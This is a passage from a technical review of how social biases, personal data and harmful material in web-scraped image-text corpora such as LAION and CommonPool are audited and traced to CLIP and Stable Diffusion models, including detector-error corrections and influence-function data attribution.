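The Stanford team also thought these images had probably helped image generators produce harmful outputs. That is plausible, but counting the images cannot show it, and a model might produce similar outputs by combining ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography.

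### Personal data, and how many hits survive a check

Personal data in a corpus is a privacy problem rather than a harmful association, though the two overlap when a caption gives someone's name along with their religion or sexual orientation. The audit of CommonPool by Hong and colleagues is also valuable because they checked their automatic results by hand and reported how many they confirmed.

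The researchers first ran Microsoft's Presidio, a program that looks for names, addresses, card numbers and similar details, on the captions and on text extracted from the images. It flagged thousands of supposed identity and account numbers in the sample of 12.8 million pairs, but many were random strings of digits. The researchers therefore used it only to suggest candidates, and counted what they could confirm. They found real credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates.

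The researchers searched for résumés in a sample of one thousandth of CommonPool. Words such as "resume" and "cover letter" appeared in the text of 3,634 images that they could download, and 805 of these showed a legible document that was not an obvious template or fake. They then looked for each person online and found at least three matching details, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year, for 168 of the résumés. From this they estimated that the full collection holds between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés. This is a minimum, because many real people have no public profile and many résumés use other words.

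CommonPool's download program blurs every face that its detection software found. To look for faces the software had missed, Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 images. It reported faces in 1,445 images where the original software had found none. They confirmed by hand that 854 of these images contained real human faces; the rest contained drawings or no face. Scaled up to the full dataset, that comes to between 100 and 119 million images with unblurred faces, most of them small. The true number is probably higher, since both detectors will have missed some of the same faces.

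The face blurring also matters for tracing stereotypes. It is optional, so two developers who use CommonPool may train on different pictures. CommonPool's curators found that models trained on the blurred version could still classify race and gender much better than chance, because of either clothing and surroundings or faces the software missed.

### Correcting a count for detector errors

The rarer a category is, the more false alarms distort its count. The share of pairs that a detector flags, q, has two parts:

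q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the true share of harmful pairs, s is the detector's sensitivity (the proportion of harmful pairs that it flags), and f is its false-alarm rate (the proportion of harmless pairs that it flags). Solving for p gives the corrected estimate:

p = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

In an invented example, 1,000 of a million image-text pairs are harmful. A detector finds 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

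| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

An auditor who reported the raw figure would say that 1.09 per cent of the corpus is harmful, eleven times the true share. Only one flag in twelve is correct, even though the detector classifies 99 per cent of all pairs correctly. The formula recovers the true share: (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01) = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent.

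The correction depends on an accurate estimate of f. If the auditor tests the detector on 5,000 harmless pairs, it should flag about 50, but by chance it could easily flag 36 or 64, which would give an estimate of f anywhere between 0.72 and 1.28 per cent. The corrected share of harmful pairs is 0.41 per cent with the lower estimate and negative, which is impossible, with the higher one. For a rare category, it is therefore better to check a random sample of the flagged pairs. Among 500 of them, about 41 would be correctly flagged, which suggests that the detector has found roughly 900 harmful pairs, give or take 260.

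The harmful pairs the detector misses are harder to count. In the example, one in every 10,000 pairs it passed is harmful, so someone would have to look through tens of thousands of harmless images to estimate their number. Careful audits of rare material therefore usually report minimum figures.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between corpora. If pysentimiento wrongly flags 0.25 per cent of harmless captions and finds 80 per cent of hateful ones, the true rates would be about 0.06 per cent in LAION-400M and 0.12 per cent in LAION-2B. The hateful share would then have roughly doubled instead of rising by 15 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate differed slightly between the datasets, the hateful share might not have risen at all. Nobody has published the error rates needed to tell how much it changed.

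### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

None of these methods can detect the imbalances behind a stereotype, because that requires knowing who appears in the pictures, and captions seldom include that information. Earlier researchers had labelled small subsets or guessed gender from the pronouns in captions. Girrbach and colleagues (ICLR 2026) labelled every clearly visible person in their copy of LAION-400M.

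The researchers first used the object detector YOLO11 to draw a box around each person, setting it to accept doubtful detections so that it would miss few people. An annotator checked 200 images and found that 82.5 per cent were correct, 10 per cent had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5 per cent lacked a box for somebody. The researchers then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels didn't reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

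Three chat models labelled 3 million boxes by gender, as female, male, mixed or unclear. Girrbach and colleagues selected 100,000 of them, 25,000 for each label. Three models agreed on the label for nearly all of these boxes, but two were enough for part of the "mixed" group. The researchers used 80 per cent of this set to train a smaller and faster classifier, which then labelled the whole corpus. The classifier was right 97.2 per cent of the time on held-out boxes from the same set. That figure overstates its accuracy on typical boxes, because boxes on which several models agree are easier than average. On two outside datasets with human labels, its accuracy was 95 and 90 per cent, and the researchers attribute the lower figure partly to mistakes in the human labels.

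Race was more difficult to label. The researchers used seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. For each one, they collected a million boxes from images whose captions contained a related word, such as the name of a country. They kept a box only if all three chat models assigned it to the category that matched the caption. This left 33.5 per cent of the candidates in the Black category but only 2.7 per cent in the Latino category. The resulting classifier was 87 per cent accurate and most often confused East Asian with Southeast Asian people.

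Two people also labelled 648 images by hand. For race, the classifier's agreement with the humans had a Cohen's kappa of 0.638, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two humans agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about what race someone appears to be. For gender, the classifier never confused men with women in this check. Its errors were cases where the humans saw no clear sign of gender but the classifier assigned one, often based on clothing.

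Even with a good classifier, many of the labels assigned for a small group can be wrong. In the test set, all categories were the same size, and 92 per cent of the "Middle Eastern" labels were correct. The published scores imply that about 1.1 per cent of everyone else received that label by mistake. If Middle Eastern people made up 2 per cent of a corpus, the same error rates would make 38 per cent of the "Middle Eastern" labels wrong.

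### Who appears with crime words

The crime-word figures mentioned earlier use these labels: an excess of 57 per cent for men, 51 per cent for people labelled as Black and 206 per cent for people labelled as Middle Eastern. The baseline is each group's share of the people in LAION-400M, not its share of the world's population or of convicted criminals. If a group makes up 2 per cent of the people in the corpus and about 6.1 per cent of the people in crime-captioned images, its excess is 206 per cent. This is the right comparison for tracing a CLIP model's associations, because the model learns from departures from the corpus average. The shares appear to leave out people whose race the classifier could not determine. If such people are more common in crime pictures, including them would lower the figure for every racial group. This could happen if, for instance, many crime pictures are blurred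 stills from security cameras.

The percentages for different groups are not directly comparable, because a large group has less room to grow. If half of the people in the corpus were men, their excess could not be more than 100 per cent, and an excess of 57 per cent would mean that men made up 78.5 per cent of the people in crime-captioned images. The odds that a person in such an image is a man would then be 3.7 times as high as in the whole corpus. For the group that grows from 2 to 6.1 per cent, the odds would be 3.2 times as high. With these invented shares, crime words would be more strongly linked to men than to the smaller group, even though the percentage for men is much lower.

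The figures can include people whom the captions do not call criminals. The person in the picture may be a police officer, a lawyer, a victim or an actor. The word list includes "battery", which on a shopping site usually means a camera battery or similar, and "assassin", which appears in the titles of video games. Crime words are also common in news captions, and if news photographs show more men than other pictures do, some of the excess reflects news in general rather than crime. However, the result for men does not depend on a few ambiguous words. Of the 59 crime words that occurred in at least 100 captions, all but "felony" skewed towards men.

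The high figure for Middle Eastern people could be too low or too high. Random labelling errors would dilute the excess, so the true excess would be larger. But the classifier was trained on images that the researchers had found through country names. If many pictures with "Iraq" or "Syria" in the caption show soldiers, it may treat uniforms or weapons as signs of Middle Eastern appearance. It would then apply the label too often to pictures likely to have violent captions, which would inflate the figure.

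Other measurements gave similar results. Among captions with a positive or negative tone, 40 per cent were negative when the image showed people labelled as Middle Eastern, the highest share for any group. The share was 33 per cent for images of men and 21 per cent for images of women. However, captions that pysentimiento classified as hateful were more common with images of women. Captions can therefore be more positive about women than about men on average and still include more abuse of women, which an audit of average tone alone would miss.

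Girrbach and colleagues also looked for associations that nobody had listed in advance. They had a chat model, InternVL3-8B, describe each person, sorted the descriptions into topics, and calculated which topics were unusually common for each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault for Black men, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for white women. The chat model may have added stereotypes of its own, so these results are better for suggesting what to investigate than for proving an imbalance.

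The labels also allow a rough test of whether one web corpus can stand in for another. The researchers applied the same software to CC12M, a collection of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a similar mix of gender and race, with somewhat more white people. This gives some support for using LAION as a substitute for a closed corpus also scraped from the web, but not for one built from licensed photographs.

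### Objections to inferring gender and race

Many researchers object to this kind of labelling on principle. A photograph shows clothing, hair and skin, but not how a person identifies. A classifier with only two gender categories misgenders some people and leaves non-binary people out of the audit. The racial categories are inconsistent, since "Black" and "White" refer mainly to skin colour, "East Asian" to geography and "Latino" to ethnicity. Once there are millions of these labels, others may treat them as facts about the people in the pictures or use them for surveillance.

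Girrbach and colleagues accept most of these points but reply that models demonstrably treat people differently according to appearance, and that nobody can trace this to the data without labels for appearance. This is a good answer for the narrow purpose of tracing. A CLIP model has no access to anyone's identity either, so perceived gender is closer than self-identified gender to what it learns from. The argument does not extend to claims about individuals, and it is weaker for race than for gender because human observers agree less about race.

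The remaining danger is misuse. The researchers have made the boxes and descriptions public, but they release the gender and race labels only on request, to people who accept their terms. This makes profiling harder, but it also means fewer people will check the counts.

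## Comparing corpus statistics with model behaviour

An audit of a corpus might find that most of the images captioned "nurse" show women, and a test of the model might find that it links nurses with women. One such match is weak evidence, because anyone who checks enough words will find some that agree by chance. Researchers therefore look for a pattern across many cases. They can check whether the words with the most skewed images in a single corpus are also the words on which the model is most biased, or they can compare many models to see whether bias depends on which corpus each was trained on. Both methods are observational, because researchers compare existing corpora and models without changing the data.

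### Comparing words within one corpus

Girrbach and colleagues made the largest comparison of words, using the gender labels they had produced for LAION-400M. They combined the So-B-IT list with 3,488 social roles and occupations, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", from an earlier study of image search. They kept only words that appear in the lexical database WordNet and in at least 100 captions, which left 356 words from So-B-IT and 2,261 from the longer list.

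For each word, they collected the captions containing it, kept those whose image showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M placed the word to photographs of women than to photographs of men, in standard deviations. Each word thus became a point on a graph, with the skew in the data on one axis and the bias in the model on the other. The last step was to fit a straight line through the points and compute

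R² = 1 − (squared distances of the points from the line ÷ squared distances from the average)

R² ranges from 0, where the data's skew does not help predict the model's bias, to 1, where every point lies on the line. For the longer list, R² was 0.71 with test photographs from LAION-400M, and 0.57 and 0.64 with photographs from two other collections. Twelve CLIP models showed the same pattern. The fit was weaker for So-B-IT, probably because it includes general adjectives that often describe things other than people.

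For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, Girrbach and colleagues generated up to 500 images per word from the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word, stopping once 100 images each showed one person of recognisable gender. They used the share of women as the measure of bias. R² was 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. Both models were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, not on LAION-400M, but the researchers expected the mix of concepts to be similar.

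Statistics from LAION-400M predicted the behaviour of models trained on a different corpus about as well as they predicted the behaviour of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself. This is encouraging for anyone who has to use one web corpus as a stand-in for another, but it also means that a good fit cannot show which of several similar corpora a model learned from.

### What "60 to 70 per cent explained" means

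Girrbach and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence in the data linearly explains 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias. This figure is an R², which measures how well the corpus predicts differences between words. It does not show that balancing the data would remove 60 to 70 per cent of the bias. Suppose that, for every word, a text-to-image model drew women 20 percentage points less often than the corpus showed them. R² would be 1, even though the model had added a large bias towards men. Detecting that added bias requires checking the height and slope of the fitted line.

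Predictions can be imprecise even when R² is high, because the typical error shrinks only with the square root of the unexplained share of variance. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is √(1 − 0.64), or 0.6, of the standard deviation. If the share of women in generated images varied between words with a standard deviation of 30 points, predictions from the corpus would still typically miss by 18 points. Corpus statistics are therefore good for ranking thousands of words but much less reliable for predicting the result for a single word, and complaints are usually about a single word.

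Several things could account for the unexplained third. Both measurements contain errors, and a straight line fits badly if the true relationship is curved. Other words in the captions may also matter. For example, pilots may become associated with men because both appear with words about machinery. Girrbach and colleagues call this second-order bias transfer and leave it for future work. In Stable Diffusion, the text encoder also adds associations from its own training data.

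The same analysis was inconclusive for race because few of the people detected in the corpus carry a racial label other than "White". About 28 per cent of the people detected in LAION-400M are labelled "White", roughly four times as many as are labelled "Black", the next most common label, and more than half have no clear label. Among 100 people who appear with a given word, we would therefore expect about 7 to be labelled "Black", but chance alone could make it 2 or 12, and the expected numbers for smaller groups are lower still. That much noise would hide the relationship even if race worked in the same way as gender. The excess of some groups in crime-captioned images was detectable because that analysis pooled 63 words. The inconclusive result is therefore not evidence that racial associations come from somewhere other than the data.

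### When a model seems to exaggerate its data

Text-to-image models often look more biased than the corpus they learned from. This is puzzling, since training rewards a model for fitting the data and not for exaggerating it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated the puzzle with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and 62 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 500 training captions that mentioned it and generated 500 images from each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured amplification as

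A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. A is positive if the generated images are further from an even split. The researchers left out occupations that skewed towards women in one set and towards men in the other.

On average, Stable Diffusion 1.4 appeared to amplify the gender skew by 12.57 percentage points. But 59.5 per cent of the training captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Caption writers also mention gender more often when it is unusual for the job. Captions mentioned it for 68 per cent of the pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30 per cent for male mechanics.

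To see the effect, take an invented corpus with 1,000 pictures of mechanics, 200 of them women, and apply those two rates.

| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption states the gender | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Caption does not state it | 64 | 560 | 10% |
| All captions | 200 | 800 | 20% |

Suppose that the prompt "A photo of a mechanic" produces women 10 per cent of the time. Compared with all the captions, the model has amplified the skew by 10 points (40 − 30). Compared with only the captions that, like the prompt, say "mechanic" without stating a gender, it has reproduced the skew without amplifying it. Seshadri and colleagues found this pattern in the real data for engineers. Women appeared in 25 per cent of all the training images of engineers, but in only 10 per cent of those whose captions didn't state a gender and 10 per cent of the generated images.

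Excluding captions that stated a gender reduced average amplification from 12.57 to 8.66 points. Using only the 500 captions closest in wording to each prompt reduced it to 6.76, and doing both reduced it to 4.35. Wording matters partly because the same word can refer to different people in a caption and in a prompt. Training captions with "president" often concern the heads of companies or associations, whereas the short prompt mostly produced images of heads of state.

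The researchers also used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but many of these captions specify a man or a woman, and the model then nearly always draws a person of that gender. The fairer figure is 2.05 points, for captions that do not state a gender, although this is an average in which positive and negative values for different occupations partly cancel out.

Some amplification remains after both corrections, and its size depends on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of", although both prompts describe much the same picture. Seshadri and colleagues do not claim to have found every difference between prompts and captions.

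Investigators tracing a skew should count the captions that resemble the prompt. An investigator who counted all 1,000 mechanics would attribute a quarter of the skew to the model and might never examine the 624 captions that account for it. Girrbach and colleagues used all captions in their regression, so counting only captions without a stated gender might explain more than 64 per cent of the variation in Stable Diffusion.

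### The effect of generation settings

The same trained model can also look more or less biased depending on how its user runs it. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, varied the settings of diffusion models without retraining them. One of these settings is the guidance strength, w, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them:

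combined prediction = prediction with prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without it)

Guidance pushes the image towards whatever distinguishes the prompt from images in general, including a typical gender. As a simplified example, suppose a model has learned that women make up 25 per cent of engineers and 50 per cent of all people, and that its pictures of engineers differ from other pictures only in gender balance. With a guidance strength of w = 1, guidance ideally weights each gender by the square of its share among engineers, divided by its share among all people. That gives 0.25² ÷ 0.5 = 0.125 for women and 0.75² ÷ 0.5 = 1.125 for men, so only 10 per cent of the generated engineers would be women.

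Real systems follow this calculation only loosely, but Roos and colleagues observed the predicted pattern in small models trained on data with a known skew, such as digits on coloured backgrounds. The output could be less skewed than the training data at low guidance strengths, and was more skewed at high strengths. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing only the number of denoising steps moved the share of men from 94.9 to 98.7 per cent for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer".

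That 3.8-point difference is close to the 4.35 points of amplification that remained in Seshadri and colleagues' data after they matched captions to prompts. Guidance could account for some of the remaining amplification. The test with training captions as prompts does not rule this out, because a detailed caption often implies the person's gender and leaves less for guidance to exaggerate. Researchers who report amplification of a few points should therefore also report the settings and check that the result holds under different ones.

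### Comparing models trained on different corpora

Comparing models avoids the problem of choosing captions, since all the researcher needs to know about the data is which corpus each model was trained on. Ghate and colleagues ran 26 association tests on each of 131 CLIP models, which gave 3,406 effect sizes. They then fitted a mixed-effects regression to estimate the separate contributions of the corpus, its size, the architecture and the number of parameters, while allowing each kind of test to have its own average.

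They compared each family of corpora with CC12M, which they expected to produce the least bias because its curators had replaced names with a generic word for a person. Effect sizes were on average 0.333 higher for models trained on LAION and 0.608 higher for models trained on DFN, whose developers had trained a neural network to select high-quality pairs. Effect sizes for the other large corpora mostly fell between those two. Architecture, number of parameters and corpus size had no significant effect.

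Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to improve performance tend to increase bias, especially when a neural network selects the data. CLIP filtering enlarged the surplus of men in CommonPool, which is a plausible mechanism. However, the regression is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it first appears, because eight of the 26 tests are about flowers and insects or musical instruments and weapons, and more accurate models tend to score higher on these. DFN's high coefficient may partly reflect that its models learned harmless associations better.

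Another problem is that the regression counts any move towards the expected stereotype as an increase in bias. A model that went from associating older faces with pleasantness to associating neither age group with it would therefore count as more biased. For gender, the expected association is between women and pleasantness. In tests that compared photographs of people with words, this association was weaker in the more accurate models, with a correlation of −0.51.

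The other filtered corpora also give the conclusion little support. DataComp, a subset of CommonPool, had a coefficient of 0.360, slightly below CommonPool's 0.399, although Ghate and colleagues treat some versions of CommonPool as filtered too. The regression shows convincingly that the choice of corpus matters, but the evidence for the claim about filters comes mostly from DFN.

### Does a larger corpus make the model more biased?

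In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models trained on LAION-400M or LAION-2B. They showed each model studio portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts and had it choose among eight captions for each portrait: a human being, an animal, three species of ape, a thief, a criminal and a suspicious person. Only three of the five architectures had versions trained on both corpora, so the corpora can be compared only on those three, the largest of which is ViT-L-14. The table gives the percentage of men whose portrait the model matched to "criminal".

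| Architecture | Black men, LAION-400M | White men, LAION-400M | Black men, LAION-2B | White men, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-32 | 99.5 | 89.3 | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| ViT-B-16 | 89.0 | 62.6 | 49.5 | 26.9 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12.4 | 8.1 | 77.4 | 61.3 |

Birhane and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the share of Black men given the label is 65 points higher with the larger corpus. In the two smaller architectures, the label became less common. Whether the bias grew depends on how one defines it. In ViT-B-32, fewer men in both groups received the label, but the gap between Black and white men widened from 10 to 46 points. In ViT-L-14, the gap widened from 4 to 16 points, but the ratio between the groups fell from 1.5 to 1.3.

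The results also depend on the list of captions. In ViT-L-14, the rise in "criminal" for Black men came with an almost equal fall in "suspicious person". For white men and Latino men, the two changes also nearly cancelled out. Training on the larger corpus seems mainly to have moved these men from one insulting label to another, so a list that combined the two labels would have shown little change. Birhane and colleagues warn that a different choice of labels, wording or architecture could reverse the results.

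Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared OpenCLIP models with OpenAI's original CLIP models, whose closed corpus is the same size as LAION-400M. This let them vary the data source while keeping the corpus size and image encoder size fixed. They measured how unevenly each model assigned crime labels and unflattering descriptions to different groups, using FairFace portraits and PATA images of people in everyday scenes.

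According to the abstract, LAION data made models fairer on gender and less fair on race. The detailed results mostly show the opposite. Averaged over the three kinds of label, the LAION models had more gender skew in three of four matched comparisons and less racial skew in three of four. Moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs also had mixed effects, despite the general increase in skew described in the paper. Gender skew rose on the FairFace portraits and fell on the PATA scenes, and racial skew rose in three of four comparisons.

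Much of this instability comes from measuring skew as the relative difference between two groups' rates. If a model labels 12 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of another as criminal, the skew is 0.5. For the large encoder on FairFace, the skew between men and women was 0.23 with OpenAI's data and 2.18 with LAION-400M. But the first model labelled 13 per cent of all faces as criminal and the second only 3 per cent. With equal numbers of men and women, the gap between their rates would be about 3 percentage points in both models. Al Sahili and colleagues show that the source of the data changes a model's biases, but not which source is fairer.

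Dataset scale may matter more for subtle associations. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models for the snap judgements that people make from faces. Associations with traits that a photograph cannot show, such as trustworthiness, resembled human judgements only in models trained on the largest dataset. Facial impression biases that are more widely shared in a society also appeared more strongly in the models.

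### Why better data can look both safer and more biased

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, seem to contradict Ghate and colleagues. They tested 194 models trained on 24 datasets and found that larger and better-curated datasets were associated with less bias. However, they measured accuracy when a misleading clue is present. In one task, the model has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender is a misleading clue because few of the blond people are men. In the other, it has to recognise the type of a car pasted into a city or country scene, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The score is the accuracy for the group the model handles worst, such as blond men.

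The rank correlation between this score and dataset size was 0.57 on the hair task and 0.41 on the car task. The correlations with the number of parameters were 0.48 and 0.05. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in image encoder size. Larger encoders improved general accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, but on the car task about as many did worse as did better.

Sarridis and colleagues' evidence on curation is less clear. On the car task, models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, and they attribute the difference to curation alone. But DFNDR-2B came from the same project as the MobileCLIP2 models, the family with the highest score on this task, so the design of those models may explain part of the advantage. DFN-2B, also heavily filtered, averaged 62.8 per cent, almost the same as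 the 62.2 per cent for the loosely filtered LAION-2B.

Even so, better data can plausibly improve these scores and strengthen stereotypes at the same time. Hair colour is visible in a photograph, and cleaner captions help a model recognise it in men as well as in women. A portrait doesn't show whether someone is a criminal or trustworthy, so a model can only rely on how captions tend to describe people who look similar, and it may learn these associations more thoroughly from cleaner data too. DFN fits this account because it has the largest coefficient in Ghate and colleagues' regression and its 5-billion-pair version has the best average on the hair task. Wolfe and colleagues' finding about trustworthiness also fits.

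The results on corpus size can also be reconciled. If a larger corpus strengthens some associations and weakens others, depending on the architecture and the test, the average effect across many models and tests will be close to zero, as Ghate and colleagues found. There is no good evidence that adding web data by itself reliably strengthens or weakens stereotypes.

### What observational comparisons cannot rule out

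LAION-2B is larger than LAION-400M, but LAION also used a looser CLIP cut-off to build it, and the models trained on it often trained for longer. The LAION-2B version of ViT-B-16 processed about 34 billion examples, counting repeats, compared with about 13 billion for the LAION-400M version. Birhane and colleagues list batch size, the software that splits captions into tokens and the number of passes through the data as factors outside their control. Any of these factors could have caused some of the changes that they attribute to scale.

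Ghate and colleagues' 131 models also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they share 26 datasets, many of them drawn from Common Crawl. Each model contributes 26 effect sizes, which the regression groups by type of test, not by model. It therefore treats repeated measurements of one model as independent, which probably makes its margins of error too narrow.

Comparing words within one corpus avoids the differences between corpora, but a common cause could still explain both the corpus statistics and the model's bias. More women than men work as nurses, and almost any large collection of photographs or text will reflect this, presumably including the unreleased data used to train Stable Diffusion's text encoder. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the encoder's contribution from LAION's. An investigator could compare how well LAION, another corpus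 and employment figures each predict the bias. If they all predict it equally well, a good fit with LAION is little evidence of where the model learned the association.

Labelling errors that affect both training and generated images can also make the two sets look more alike than they are. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to label gender in both sets. If CLIP tends to label people in nurses' uniforms as women regardless of their appearance, it will exaggerate the skew towards women in both. Labelling a sample of each set by hand would reveal this.

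All these studies concern stereotypes or misleading visual clues, and none tests whether the amount of unsafe material in a corpus predicts how often a model produces unsafe output. The method might work less well for unsafe material, since the retraining experiments by Friedrich and colleagues showed that a more common category of unsafe image can contribute less to unsafe output than a rarer one.

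## Estimating which training pairs produced an output

Corpus statistics can show that most images captioned "nurse" are of women, but not which of those images, if any, made a model draw a particular nurse as a woman. Researchers use training data attribution to estimate this. They choose one output to explain, called the query, and score every training pair by estimating how the query would change if that pair had not been in the corpus. Computing exact scores would require retraining the model once per pair, or 400 million times for LAION-400M, so every practical method approximates these scores.

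### Resemblance and influence

The simplest shortcut is similarity search. An encoder such as CLIP, or DINO, which was trained without captions, turns the query and all the training images into vectors, and the investigator examines the training images closest to the query. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) reports about 10 milliseconds per search on MS COCO, a collection of about 100,000 photographs with captions written by annotators. The search doesn't require the weights of the model under investigation, so it also works for commercial systems.

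For the same reason, it reveals little about how that model learned. If a corpus contains a thousand near-identical portraits of one CEO, each will closely resemble a generated CEO, but removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A pair can also matter because of its caption, even if its image looks nothing like the query.

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) found both kinds of mismatch in CLIP models they trained on MS COCO. For one photograph, the nearest training example was a picture of a polar bear, but its estimated influence was negative, meaning that it made the model worse at matching the photograph to its caption. For another photograph, which showed giraffes but had a caption that didn't mention them, the nearest neighbours all showed giraffes, while the most helpful pairs had captions containing "a couple of animals", whatever the animals were. These influences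 are estimates too, but retraining without the pairs with the highest estimated influence worsened the match between photograph and caption about three times as much as retraining without the nearest neighbours.

### The influence function

Most attribution methods build on the influence function, which comes from robust statistics. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the average loss over n pairs. The gradient of pair i, written g_i, lists how fast that pair's loss rises as each weight increases. At the minimum, the gradients of all n pairs add up to zero.

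Removing pair i upsets this balance, and the weights have to move until the remaining gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the average loss, which a matrix called the Hessian, H, records. Where the loss curves steeply, a small movement restores the balance. The shift in the weights is approximately

shift = H⁻¹ g_i ÷ n

The last step converts this shift into a change in the query. If q is the gradient of the query's loss, multiplying it by the shift gives the expected rise in that loss. Leaving out the constant n gives the usual score:

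influence of pair i = q · H⁻¹ g_i

A positive score means the query's loss would rise without the pair, so the pair helped the model produce this output. A negative score means the pair hindered it.

In an invented example, a model has only two weights. Many training pairs depend on the first weight, so the loss has a high curvature of 10 along it. Few pairs depend on the second, so the curvature along it is only 1. The query's gradient is (2, 1).

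| Training pair | Gradient | Product with the query's gradient | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 2 × 3/10 + 1 × 0/1 = 0.6 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | 3 | 2 × 0.5/10 + 1 × 2/1 = 2.1 |
| C | (2, −1) | 3 | 2 × 2/10 − 1 × 1/1 = −0.6 |

Multiplying the gradients directly would rank A first and tie B and C. Dividing by the curvature ranks B first, because few other pairs could replace it, and shows that training on C raises the query's loss. A is like one of the thousand near-identical portraits, in that many similar pairs could replace it. With 1,000 pairs in the corpus, removing B would raise the query's loss by about 0.0021.

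The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss around it is shaped like a bowl. Neither is quite true of large neural networks, and influence functions can be unreliable for them. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds also produce different models, and no training pair can explain that difference. Size is another obstacle, because for a model with 100 million weights, the Hessian has 10 quadrillion entries and the gradients of 400 million pairs have another 40 quadrillion.

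### Shrinking the gradients

TRAK makes the calculation manageable. Park, Georgiev and colleagues first treat the trained model as linear in its weights close to their final values. This turns the problem into logistic regression with the gradients as inputs, for which statisticians already had a good approximation of the effect of removing one example. They then multiply every gradient by the same matrix of random numbers, which shrinks it from millions of entries to a few thousand. By a classic result, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, this very probably leaves the products between gradients almost unchanged, and those products are all that the score needs. If φ_i is the shrunken gradient of pair i, φ_q that of the query, and Φ the table of all the shrunken training gradients, then

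score of pair i = φ_q · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ_i × (1 − p_i)

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian, and p_i is the probability the model gives the right answer for pair i. In the earlier batch with a nurse, a bicycle and a bowl of soup, the nurse's own caption had a share of 0.67 before the update and 0.90 after it. The last factor would fall from 0.33 to 0.10, since a pair the model already matches confidently has little further effect on the weights.

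The researchers repeat the calculation for several models, each trained on a random part of the data, to average out the effect of random seeds. They then set small scores to zero, reasoning that an output usually depends on only a few training examples. That assumption is reasonable for a picture of a particular object. But if many thousands of pairs each strengthen a stereotype slightly, setting small scores to zero could delete most of the evidence, so an investigator should also look at the original scores.

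The output that Park, Georgiev and colleagues traced for CLIP was how reliably a model matches an image to its own caption, and the caption to the image, among the other pairs in a batch. The formula works for any output that has a gradient, so an investigator could instead use the score from an association test, such as how much closer a face lies to crime words than to neutral words. The researchers did not try this.

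TRAK was about as accurate as earlier methods that trained thousands of models, but needed roughly a hundredth of the computing. It still works best with many models, although in tests on a small image classifier, 100 saved versions from five training runs did nearly as well as 100 separate runs. Storage would be manageable even for LAION-400M, since 4,000 numbers per pair come to about 6.4 terabytes for each model. Computing the gradients is more demanding because it takes a forward and a backward pass through the model for every pair, much like one epoch of training.

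### Why a CLIP pair has two kinds of influence

The ordinary influence function assumes that each training example has its own term in the loss and that removing the example removes only that term. A CLIP pair has such a term, but it also serves as a wrong answer for every other pair in its batch, so removing it changes their losses too. Removing the bicycle pair from the example batch would leave only two candidate captions for the nurse image. The probability of the right caption would rise from 0.67 to 0.88, and the loss for that image would fall from 0.41 to 0.13. TRAK scores each pair on its own matching task and leaves out its effect on the other pairs.

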